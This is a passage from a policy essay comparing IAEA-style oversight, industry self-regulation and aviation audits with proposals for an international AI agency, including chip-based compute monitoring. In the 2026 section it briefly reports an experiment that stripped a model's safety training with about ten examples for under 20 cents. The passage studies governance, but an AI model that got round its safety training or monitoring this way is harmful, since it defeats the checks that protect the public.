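Total toxic emissions from the industry nevertheless fell by nearly half in the same period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more completely and so looked dirtier than they were. The study measured routine pollution, not the risk of another Bhopal.

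The industry eventually tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research that year by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King cites a federal report that said his and Lenox's findings helped bring about the reform.

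Barnett and King studied how Responsible Care affected the industry's reputation. They collected 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They then followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident, leaving out the company responsible. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

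This confirms that a disaster makes each company more exposed to the mistakes of others. It also shows that an industry may be able to remove that exposure without becoming cleaner any faster. Barnett and King think the programme worked through outreach. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and an emergency centre gave out information after accidents. But they did not measure outreach directly, and members' plants may have become safer in ways that emissions data miss, which would have given investors good reason to worry less. Investors are less likely to have simply forgotten Bhopal, because the time since the disaster had no significant effect in Barnett and King's tests.

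### Reassurance instead of safety

An industry that fears public anger can make its plants safer or make people less afraid, and the second is often cheaper. Suppose the same 20 companies together have a 1% chance of an accident each year. The upgrade would halve that chance for a total of $50 million a year. A publicity campaign would cost $10 million a year and halve the $10 billion that an accident would cost the companies that didn't cause it.

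| Industry's choice | Yearly spending | Expected accident losses to the industry | Total cost to the industry | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $120 million | $120 million | $300 million |
| Upgrade only | $50 million | $60 million | $110 million | $150 million |
| Publicity only | $10 million | $70 million | $80 million | $300 million |
| Both | $60 million | $35 million | $95 million | $150 million |

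Without publicity, the industry gains $10 million a year by upgrading. With publicity, the upgrade saves only $35 million and no longer covers its cost, so the industry's best choice is publicity without the upgrade. The reassurance that publicity provides weakens the pressure that was supposed to make the industry strict.

Blix's 1986 speech contained both responses. He compared Chernobyl's damage with the routine deaths from coal, complained that the media created needless anxiety, and predicted that nuclear power "will also not be stopped". He also proposed treaties on early warning and emergency help, and found the case for binding minimum safety rules convincing. Governments concluded the two treaties within months but never accepted the binding rules. Blix told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 (*Atomic Agency Chief Upbeat on Nuclear Safety*) that the public now demanded higher safety standards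 of nuclear power than of any other industry.

Reassurance can be honest. Coal does kill many people, and Csereklyei reviews research that found the public rates nuclear power as far more dangerous than experts do. If the fear is exaggerated, correcting it is a public service. Critics who accuse the IAEA of playing down the health effects of Chernobyl have to show that its estimates are wrong, not just that they are reassuring.

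The best evidence that an agency is strict about safety is action that hinders its promotion of the technology, such as tightening standards during a building boom, years after the last accident, or publishing a damaging review of a project it helped to plan. Data collected outside the agency should also show lower radiation doses and fewer equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. The number of reported near misses is a poor guide by itself, because it may rise at first if the agency succeeds in making operators more honest.

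A strict programme that publishes its findings should help outsiders tell good operators from bad ones, so that an accident does less damage to the good ones. Barnett and King did not find this pattern with Responsible Care. Accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme began, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere. This is roughly what one would expect if the programme reassured people about the industry in general.

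### How aviation punishes weak oversight

The closest international comparison is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under its founding treaty, signed in Chicago in 1944, one of the agency's aims is to "insure the safe and orderly growth" of international civil aviation. That is close to a mixed mandate, and air travel has since grown enormously while becoming much safer.

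ICAO has audited its member states since 1999. Its auditors examine how well each government supervises airlines, not the airlines themselves, including whether the state has proper aviation laws, enough trained inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting faults. ICAO publishes the percentage of the audit's requirements that each state meets, and the world average is around 70%. It also publicly flags any state whose failings pose an immediate risk to international flights.

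The audits matter because other governments act on them. Under the Chicago treaty, a state has to recognise another state's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the other state meets the minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York. Airlines from a country that fails the assessment cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006 and sometimes bans every airline from a country.

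ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the government certified airlines. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO publicly flagged the country in June, and the American regulator downgraded it in December. By then the Thai government had moved aviation safety to a new regulator and left a separate department to run regional airports, a version of what is known in nuclear law as effective separation. Inspectors then re-examined the country's airlines one by one, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

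Thailand lost business because of weak inspection without having had a disaster, whereas nuclear power normally does so only after an accident. One case cannot show that the audits prevent crashes, and better aircraft and navigation account for much of aviation's safety improvement. But the case does show that a growing industry can give a government an urgent reason to fix its regulator.

The penalty came mostly from governments protecting their own citizens, though ICAO's findings made it possible. ICAO's wish for aviation to grow may have helped make the audits acceptable to members, but an organisation concerned only with safety could have published the same scores.

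A reactor stays in one country, so foreign governments have fewer ways to refuse it than they have with an aircraft, but they do have some. As a condition of joining, the European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close their oldest Soviet-designed reactors. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus in 2020, when a Russian-built plant that it considers unsafe started up near its border. Foreign lenders and reactor suppliers could impose similar conditions. Most such pressure depends on a neighbour or supplier having something to withhold, so a country that finances its own reactor and uses all the electricity at home would escape much of it.

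### When growth makes a promoter strict

In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King argues that self-regulation will realise its potential only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. The cases above suggest that a promoter's self-interest also depends on outside pressure. Some person or body has to be able to see faults before they cause an accident, and to make the operator pay soon enough to affect the people making decisions.

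| Case | Who could see faults early | Who could punish | When the cost came |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors after 1979 | INPO and the regulator | Peers, insurer, regulator | Within a year or two |
| Airlines from abroad | ICAO and foreign regulators | Importing states | Within weeks or months |
| Responsible Care before its reform | Mostly the companies themselves | Hardly anyone | Rarely |
| Soviet reactors before Chernobyl | State engineers | Nobody outside the state | After the accident |

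Delay can cancel the incentive even when the other conditions hold. Suppose a weakness in a reactor will become dangerous in 20 years, and the promoter discounts future money at 7% a year. A $60 million loss in 20 years counts as about $15 million today, so the promoter will reject a repair that costs $20 million now.

The IAEA meets these conditions unevenly. Its review missions can find faults early, but only when a state invites them, and that state has a say in whether the report is published. The Agency cannot penalise an operator, although lenders and neighbouring countries could use its findings to do so if they had them. Time is the hardest condition, because a director general serves four-year terms and a reactor that the Agency helps a country plan today may run for 60 years. Publishing every review within a few months would make some of the consequences of poor safety arrive sooner,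 but the states with the most to hide might stop inviting reviewers. Aviation avoided that problem by making audits compulsory for member states, which the IAEA's members refused to do for safety reviews after Fukushima.

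## What is there to capture in an agency that cannot enforce?

IAEA members refused to accept compulsory reviews, which limits what the Agency can do for safety. Defenders of the mixed mandate use this limit in their fourth argument, that companies and governments gain little by capturing an agency that decides nothing. After Fukushima, Amano told critics that the Agency was not a "nuclear safety watchdog" and that its member states were responsible for safety, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation.

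| Subject | What the IAEA can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Write and publish them | Make a state follow them, except in projects it assists |
| Reactors | Send a review team if the state invites one | Enter uninvited, license, fine or shut down |
| National regulators | Compare their practice with the standards and recommend changes | Overrule them |
| Accidents | Pass on information and arrange help | Take charge of the response |
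| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Serve as its secretariat | Rule on whether a party complies |

### How the limits came about

The Statute's drafters assumed that the Agency would supply so many projects that its safety rules would become binding in much of the world, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the Agency published in 1997. Fischer had helped to negotiate the Statute and worked for the Agency until 1981. The Agency never supplied projects on that scale. It also never formally appointed a safety inspector, although its health and safety staff apparently made a few inspections in the early 1960s. In February 1976 the Board replaced routine safety inspections with advisory missions that need the state's agreement. Since then, the Agency's firmest power over safety, the right to inspect projects it assists, has been mainly a formal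 one.

The Board decided in 1974 that a new series of reactor safety codes would be recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. After the Three Mile Island accident, Director General Sigvard Eklund proposed treaties on reporting accidents and on emergency help, but the Board thought guidelines would be enough. Seven years after Three Mile Island, the world did not learn about the Chernobyl accident for two days, and governments then quickly agreed to both treaties. The experts who began drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992 left the Agency's codes out of it because they feared that a treaty would freeze standards that needed frequent revision.

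Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the Agency at a distance while things went well and gave it a larger role after accidents. Hibbs adds that the scale of the accident matters. Chernobyl was so serious that the Soviet Union lost its political leverage, whereas members resisted major changes more successfully after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

### One review cycle under the Convention

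The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on its parties to review each other. Each party reports every three years, and the latest cycle ended in April 2026. The Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) describes the steps in the review.

1. In September 2024 the parties met to organise the cycle and divided themselves into seven groups. Each group mixed states with nuclear programmes of different sizes and states without any reactors.
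2. By 1 September 2025 each party had to submit a national report on how it was carrying out the convention, including its response to problems that earlier reviews had raised.
3. The other parties had until 15 December to send written questions about the reports.
4. Each party had until 16 March 2026 to answer.
5. The review meeting opened in Vienna on 13 April. In the first week, states presented their reports to their groups and took more questions. Each group then agreed on a review of every state by consensus, naming good practices, challenges and suggestions.
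6. In the second week, all the parties discussed common problems and adopted a summary report, again by consensus.
7. Ninety days after the meeting, the IAEA posts the national reports on its website, except where a party objects to publishing its own.

The parties take much of this seriously. They sent 5,481 written questions, an average of about 64 for each report, and answered 96% of them on time. But 13 of the 98 parties sent no report and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less than some other gaps. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, reported late, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not respond to the written questions it received.

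The groups recorded about as much praise as criticism: 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. The parties noted that some groups judged differently from others. Each state belongs to the group that reviews it, and the group decides by consensus, so each state has a say in the wording of its own review. Nobody can penalise a state that ignores the result, although it must report on its challenges at the next meeting, in April 2029.

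### The commitment that disappeared in 2011

When ministers met in Vienna in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Amano asked countries with nuclear power to agree to "systematic, periodic peer reviews by the IAEA", as CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests* reports. The IAEA (2011) set out the details for its Board. The Agency could review one plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. All member states would see the findings, and the Agency would return to check that the host had acted on them. States could consent in advance, so no treaty amendment would be needed. By the Agency's account, the representatives at the conference broadly supported these ideas.

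Over the summer, governments commented on several drafts of the plan. The Agency dropped the one-in-ten target and the random selection. A later draft still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but the version of 29 August only "strongly encouraged" them to "voluntarily host" such reviews. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) named the United States, India, Pakistan and China among the states that wanted safety to remain mainly a national matter. It also listed France, which exports reactors, among those asking for stricter international action. According to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*, diplomats blamed the weaker plan above all on American pressure.

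The Board adopted the plan by consensus in September. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reports that Canada had called the draft "a timid response". The final text allowed the IAEA to publish the results of a review only if the state concerned agreed.

Both sides of the debate about capture can use this episode. France's position supports the idea that a country selling reactors may want strict safety checks, though France may also have expected its own plants to pass them more easily than its rivals' plants. Yet the governments that resisted the checks worked hard to shape the Agency's rules, and they won the right to have no review at all. Defenders cite the Agency's weakness as protection against capture, but that weakness is partly the work of the states it would otherwise have reviewed. Those states had other motives too, including the principle that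 each government is responsible for its own reactors.

### Why capture might not be worth the trouble

A reactor company that wants looser regulation has more to gain from influencing its national regulator than from influencing the IAEA. A national regulator can save the company hundreds of millions of dollars by accepting a cheaper design or a shorter shutdown. The most the company can get from the IAEA is a softer recommendation, which a strict national regulator may ignore. *UK's report on progress with the implementation of the relevant actions* (UK government, 2013), for example, states that the UK keeps its own standard wherever that is higher than the Agency's.

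Anyone trying to capture the Agency would also have to persuade a lot of people. Experts and governments from many countries help draft each standard, and some of them represent competing industries or neighbouring countries that fear an accident. A review team usually comes from several countries and breaks up after the visit, so nobody can build a long relationship with it, as a company can with a local inspector. The Agency also issues no licences and imposes no fines, so its officials have few favours to offer.

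Fischer's account of governments keeping the Agency at a distance fits this argument, since governments would have given it more attention if they had had much to gain by controlling it. Defenders of the argument can also admit that the Agency has faults and still hold that a biased adviser does far less harm than a biased regulator.

### What people still want from the Agency

Governments and companies have fought over several of the Agency's activities that have no legal force, yet the argument depends on legal power being the only thing worth capturing.

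One thing to capture is the text of the standards. When the Agency began its reactor safety codes in 1974, some Western European experts resisted, and some people suspected the United States of using the codes to impose its own standards on the growing French and German industries. Fischer calls the suspicion unfounded, but it shows that people expected a non-binding text to affect sales. That was reasonable, because many regulators base their own rules on the Agency's. In 1987, 47 states told the Agency that their regulatory bodies were generally set up in line with its recommendations. British regulators base their safety principles on the Agency's standards, though they sometimes go further.

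Information about faults also has commercial value. The Agency tried for years to set up a worldwide system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants. Fischer writes that it met resistance, apparently because some regarded the information as confidential. He adds that the reports could have embarrassed a manufacturer by showing that its design was prone to accidents. A smaller system run by Western countries came first, and the Agency opened it to its own members in 1983.

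The choice of reviewers affects how a team interprets what it sees. Reviewers come mostly from other national regulators, and some countries supply many of them. In 2013, Britain was providing experts for about four reviews of regulators a year. Reviewers know that a colleague from the country they are visiting may later review their own country, which gives them reason both to be polite and to prepare well.

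The wording of a review's findings and the decision whether to publish them influence what the public learns. The governments of reactor vendors urge newcomers to host reviews because refusing looks like concealment, but this pressure works fully only if the public also sees the findings. A government that can host a review and then withhold the report avoids the suspicion that comes with refusing, without risking exposure.

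Reassurance is probably the most valuable of these, and honest reviewers make it more valuable. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have sound regulators and 20 have weak ones. A strict team gives good reports to 72 of the sound regulators and 4 of the weak ones, so a country with a good report has about a 95% chance of having a sound regulator. If every team praised everyone, that chance would be 80%, which the public could have assumed without any reports. Now suppose one weak regulator gets a lenient team while all the others get strict ones. The public would still think it had about a 95% chance of being sound. The better the Agency's reputation, the more a government gains from one undeserved good report, even though the Agency cannot enforce anything.

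A dispute in 2026 shows how much states value recognition. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant since 2022, and Russia tried to report on the plant under the Convention. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government objected that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. A national report carries no legal penalty or reward, but allowing Russia's would have implied that Russia had jurisdiction over the plant.

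The Agency's public statements are also worth capturing, though it may have needed no outside persuasion to promote nuclear power. Fischer recalls that in the early years its safety staff would praise nuclear power's safety and environmental advantages. A symposium the Agency held with the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1970 concluded that nuclear stations pollute far less than other thermal power stations. Fischer thinks this may have been correct at the time but reflected complacency. In October 1980, a year and a half after Three Mile Island, an Agency conference in Stockholm found "no factors related to safety that limit the use and development of nuclear power". The conference also identified the interaction between operators and their machines as a weakness, so it was not simply advertising. Still, a safety body with no promotional objective would have had less reason to frame its conclusion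 in terms of the industry's growth.

### Japan, 2007

In 2007 Japan asked the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Readers can compare the review team's report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), with what investigators found after Fukushima.

Japan set the scope of the review, which covered power plants but not radiation protection. A small team visited in February to go through NISA's self-assessment and choose topics. The full team of ten experts from nine countries and three IAEA staff members came for six days in June. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. France had hosted the first full review of this kind the year before. The IAEA describes these missions as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and as "neither an inspection nor an audit."

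The team applied the IAEA's standard on effective separation. It noted that NISA was attached to the ministry's energy agency, and that both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. It also noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and that the ministry had based its strategic plan on that priority. It concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency. Its only proposed change, made as a suggestion rather than a recommendation, was that Japanese law could express this more clearly in future. The finding did not cover the minister, to whom both agencies answered.

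An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and had resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission said the regulators' independence from the ministries that promoted nuclear power was a mockery. It also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi.

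The 2007 team was badly wrong about independence, or at least far too willing to accept a legal arrangement as evidence of how officials behaved. The reason is less clear. The documents contain no sign that the IAEA's promotional staff influenced the finding. The outside reviewers mostly came from regulators, and the staff who prepared the mission worked in the Agency's safety department. The mission's design is a simpler explanation. The host invited the team, limited its subject and supplied most of its documents, and the visit was short. A separate safety agency that used the same kind of mission might well have reached the same conclusion. A critic can answer that an agency responsible for promotion had little incentive to adopt a harsher kind of review.

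The team was right about other things. It recommended that Japan clarify how NISA and the advisory Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work. A Japanese regulator who assisted a later mission said that the team also raised problems with inspections and that Japan did nothing about them. In 2015 the IAEA's report on the Fukushima accident criticised both the unclear division of responsibility and the rigid inspection programme. The Agency could not make Japan act on its advice before the accident.

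Japan continued to use the Agency's assessments in the meantime. In July 2007, a strong earthquake struck TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant, weeks after the review team had visited it. NISA, the regulator, welcomed the first IAEA report on the damage in its *Release of the IAEA Mission Report (Summary)* (2007), and then asked for another visit. World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008) reports that the second team confirmed there had been no significant damage to the parts important to safety. This may well have been correct, but it was worth more to Japan coming from an international team than from the regulator or the company.

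The Japanese government replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, in 2012. An IAEA mission in 2016 found that the new regulator had "demonstrated independence and transparency" but needed more technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). A follow-up team later found that Japan had strengthened its inspections. The Agency's advice seems to have worked much better once the government had its own reasons to follow it.

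### How often the reviewers come and return

The Agency's best-known plant reviews, by its Operational Safety Review Teams, began in 1982. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* gives the rate as six to eight a year. Amano's 2011 plan would have required about 15 a year if each mission covered one of the world's roughly 440 reactors, though a team can review several reactors at the same plant in one visit.

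The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up visits it made to plants between 2012 and 2018 and concluded that operators act promptly on its findings. If it made six to eight initial reviews a year, it followed up roughly 60% to 80% of them, but this estimate is rough because the yearly figure may include follow-ups. The IAEA also counted five missions in 2016 to review national regulators in countries with operating plants. Two were full reviews, in Japan and South Africa, and three were follow-ups.

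The IAEA compiles all of these figures itself. A high follow-up rate is encouraging, but a plant that has ignored its reviewers has little reason to invite them back, so the 35 cases probably make operators look more responsive than they are. The analysis also measures only whether operators dealt with what the teams found, not whether the teams missed any hazards. The parliamentary inquiry's findings on NISA matter because they came from people with no stake in the mission's success.

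A 2009 directive led European Union regulators to agree on a ten-year cycle in which each country hosts a review of its regulator, so these reviews do not depend only on governments' goodwill. Several of these countries are IAEA members and important nuclear states, so governments can accept regular reviews when their legal system already has institutions that hold them to such duties.

### Three charges of bias

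Critics who believe promotion has biased the Agency's public health work usually cite an agreement with the World Health Organization (WHO) and two sets of findings.

- Critics say that a 1959 agreement lets the IAEA block the WHO's research on radiation, because it requires each organisation to consult the other before starting work in which both have a substantial interest. The two bodies reply that the clause only requires consultation, and that the WHO remains free to do its own health work.
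- Critics say that the IAEA understates the deaths from Chernobyl, citing Greenpeace's 2006 estimate of about 93,000 fatal cancers against the 6,600 that a conference held by the IAEA, the WHO and the European Commission calculated in 1996 for 7.1 million residents of contaminated areas. The IAEA replies that its figures come from joint scientific work with other organisations, and the 1996 conference itself urged caution because the assumptions behind them were uncertain.
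- Critics, including the Chinese government, say that the IAEA gave political cover to Japan's release of treated water from Fukushima when it found in 2023 that the plan met its standards, since it reviewed the plan at Japan's request and did not compare it with the alternatives. The IAEA replies that the decision was Japan's, that its report neither recommended nor endorsed it, and that independent experts and laboratories in several countries checked the data.

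The water case supports the point about reassurance whichever side is right about the science. Even though the Agency can truthfully say that it did not endorse the plan, the government that asked for the review can still tell its neighbours that the IAEA found the plan safe.

### What weakness costs

The tension between the second and fourth defences also affects the other two. A state that can ignore the Agency's safety advice gains little from the Agency's experts, and an agency that wants strict safety so that the industry can grow has few ways to achieve it.

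An agency's weakness could still be harmless if it reduced good and bad effects equally, but the two may depend on different audiences. A government decides whether to act on the agency's criticism, while the public, neighbours and lenders decide whether to believe its praise. Imagine 100 reviews that each find a fault, where fixing a fault does the public 10 points of good. Ten of the reviews also give undeserved praise, which does the public 30 points of harm whenever people believe it and relax.

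| Criticism that governments act on | Praise that the public believes | Gain from fixed faults | Harm from false reassurance | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 150 | +350 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 30 | +70 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 150 | −50 |

In the first two rows the reviews are worth having, and the Agency's influence affects only how much they are worth. In the last row, governments ignore most of the Agency's criticism but its good name still reassures people, so the reviews do more harm than good even though nine out of ten are honest. Japan between 2007 and 2011 looks closest to that case. It left the criticism of its inspections unanswered, and the IAEA had published a finding that Japan's regulator was effectively independent.

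## What proposed AI agencies would share and what they would oversee

The IAEA's record suggests three things to look for in a plan for an international AI agency: what member states would receive, what the agency would check, and what it could withhold from a state that failed the check. Few plans cover all three. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that most were vague about the features an institution would need to spread AI's benefits and limit its risks. It left open whether AI needs a single body like the IAEA to do both.

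Most of the plans below concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A company makes such a model in a training run that uses a very large number of specialised chips for months. Researchers call this computing power compute. Only a few companies can pay for the largest runs, and the chips are in buildings that are hard to hide, so several authors want an agency to track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

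### Belfield's IAEA for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explicitly proposes a mixed mandate. His International AI Agency would write standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect for compliance, and promote research, access and benefit-sharing (giving states a share in a technology, its products or its proceeds).

Belfield takes the mandate from Article II of the IAEA Statute, which pairs promotion with a promise about military use, the concern behind safeguards. That promise covers only help that the IAEA itself gives or supervises. Belfield's agency would have to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way, whether or not the agency had helped them. His version also includes safety in the founding objective, which Article II does not. An earlier proposal by Reinmar Nindler,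 for an agency to enforce a treaty on safe AI research, stays closer to Article II. According to Maas and Villalobos, Nindler's agency would promise only that its own assistance served no military purpose, although it would also draft safety protocols.

Belfield uses "safeguards" to mean standards against accidents as well as theft and misuse. He also describes the IAEA as monitoring whether power plants meet agreed standards of safety and security, but the IAEA largely lacks the power to send inspectors to check safety. An AI agency with that power would go further than the IAEA in this respect.

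He expects the agency to grow out of existing arrangements in five phases.

1. National AI institutes test the newest models. Belfield expected them to do this during 2025, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.
2. The institutes share data, methods and staff through an international network. Once they agree on the best way to run a test and their governments adopt it, they have a standard.
3. Governments use the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 to agree on levels of risk and on what companies must do when a model reaches one.
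4. The agency starts to check compliance. It first compares what companies publish with what they promised and with independent findings, and later monitors chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

The remote monitoring in the fourth phase could work without revealing what a company is doing. The monitor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run answers late. A similar test can show roughly where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the monitor.

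The plan has a timetable for oversight but not for promotion, since none of its five phases gives a member state anything. Belfield says only that benefit-sharing could include building skills and computing infrastructure, and setting joint priorities for projects that use AI for public goods. He points to a French government commission that, before the 2025 Paris summit, proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization with binding standards.

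The larger incentive comes from a separate treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement and compares to the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The rule would affect very little of the chip trade, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is this advanced. The companies that make these chips, and the equipment for making them, are in a handful of countries allied with the United States. Newer chips also make older ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state could not stockpile chips and then ignore the rules. The IAEA has no similar lasting leverage over a hospital that already has its radiotherapy source.

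Under this arrangement, the agency would decide who may buy the chips, while companies would own them and sell them at market prices. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, and he grants that states left waiting for approval could resent it as many resent the NPT. The plan depends on his assumption that better models will keep needing more compute. He writes that his scenarios become much less attractive if developers can match those models with far less.

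### Designs that divide the work

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's own regulator enforced international standards, as aviation auditors do, and leave that regulator to inspect companies. According to Maas and Villalobos, the designers preferred this to IAEA-style inspection because fewer outsiders would see industrial secrets and the organisation could set and enforce standards with more agility. Governments unable to monitor companies themselves could have the organisation do it.

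Other states would put up trade barriers against any jurisdiction without a certificate, and against any whose supply chains contained AI from an uncertified one. A certified country would keep its access to foreign markets, but the organisation would not have to give it chips, money or models. Belfield thinks this organisation differs only in degree from the agency he proposes, because either body could do some of both kinds of checking.

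Lewis Ho and colleagues split the work among four institutions in a paper of the same year.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists know about the technology's opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance, for instance by finding and inspecting large data centres.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems with pooled money and spread access to them.
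- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with a large supply of compute and access to companies' models.

The Collaborative would mostly handle promotion and the Governance Organisation oversight, but Ho and colleagues intended the two to stay linked. They suggested that access to technology through the Collaborative could persuade states to accept the rules. They also acknowledged that the Collaborative might accidentally spread dangerous technology while doing little for poor countries, and that the Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build AI.

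Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) borrows from Eisenhower's speech proposing the IAEA. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, states under this proposal would regulate frontier AI at home, share AI's benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs such as chips to states that don't take part. O'Keefe's bargain is close to Belfield's, but all three duties fall on governments, which could carry them out with or without a central agency.

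In 2023, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the proposal closest to pure oversight. They wanted an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for an International AI Safety Agency and also for an institution like the IAEA to share AI's benefits with poorer countries.

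Suppose a middle-income country has no AI regulator and wants to fill a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips. Under Belfield's plan, it would have to pass laws, set up a regulator and satisfy the agency before suppliers could ship the chips. If it later broke the rules, it would not get the next generation of chips. Under Trager's plan, it could buy the chips at once, but its companies would struggle to sell AI products to certified countries until its regulator passed an audit. Under Ho's plan, the Governance Organisation could help write the country's rules while the Collaborative offered it access to a model. If the country then ignored the rules, it would lose that access only if the Collaborative had agreed to act on the Governance Organisation's findings. Under O'Keefe's plan, the governments in the arrangement would have to decide among themselves whether the country had kept its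 commitments.

### A consortium that builds the technology

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is the AI proposal closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Only one secure international facility could develop the most advanced AI, and everyone else would have to stay below a fixed limit on compute.

MAGIC's members would share what the facility produced, after checking that it was safe. The first products might be scientific advances like AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Later ones might be systems that do much of the work people now do, and members would divide the income. States might not see the research itself, and the proposal assumes that the income and the added safety would be enough to make them join. One institution would decide how fast to develop the technology, when a system is safe enough to release, and who profits. It would have no other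 developers to oversee, except any that broke the limit.

Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together. The project would be separate from the agency he proposes, so the agency could in principle inspect it.

### Two plans from 2026

Monitoring chips would miss some dangers, because a finished model can be copied. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a training run produces, and anyone can download such a model and alter it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The experiment also worked on closed models that customers were allowed to adjust. A regulator that watches only large training runs would miss such changes, because they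 need very little compute.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless opposes keeping weights from poorer countries. Most of them cannot train advanced models, so published ones are among their few routes to AI that they control. He predicts that people denied access will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and other places that nobody supervises. His alternative is to build checks into the chips and give a multilateral body, comparable in function to the IAEA, a role in governing them. The first rules would be modest:

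1. Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on registered machines, so that nobody can make secret copies.
3. Chips report at intervals that they still comply, and lose some of their capability if they do not.

Development banks or special funds would subsidise the first such chips for health services, farming advice and schools in the global South. Regional organisations such as the African Union would do the checking there. The subsidised chips would contain the monitoring equipment, so no ministry would have to choose between the benefit and oversight. Gomes concedes that existing chips would stay outside the system for years and that the system depends on the cooperation of a very small number of manufacturers.

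*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) has a longer list of benefits. It includes training and other support for developing countries, along with controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data. AI development funds would be run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks. The paper's precedents include the World Health Organization's help to national health systems and the trade rules on technology transfer.

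### What "benefits" can mean

Promises to share AI's benefits often lack detail. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has one sentence on the subject, in which states agree to work in good faith towards measures that distribute the benefits globally. It does not specify an amount or a body to do the work. The next article is far more detailed, with a hotline between leaders, a duty to report dangerous development and protection for whistleblowers.

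According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), people who call for benefit-sharing usually have at least one of three motives. Some want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to shape the technology rather than rent it from abroad. The third motive is geopolitical, since a leading state may share to win partners, enlarge its companies' markets or persuade others to accept safety rules. The paper also distinguishes three things to share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

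The table below subdivides their three categories and adds safety know-how, which matters for the comparison with the IAEA. The last column is there because an agency can enforce a condition only while it still has something to withhold.

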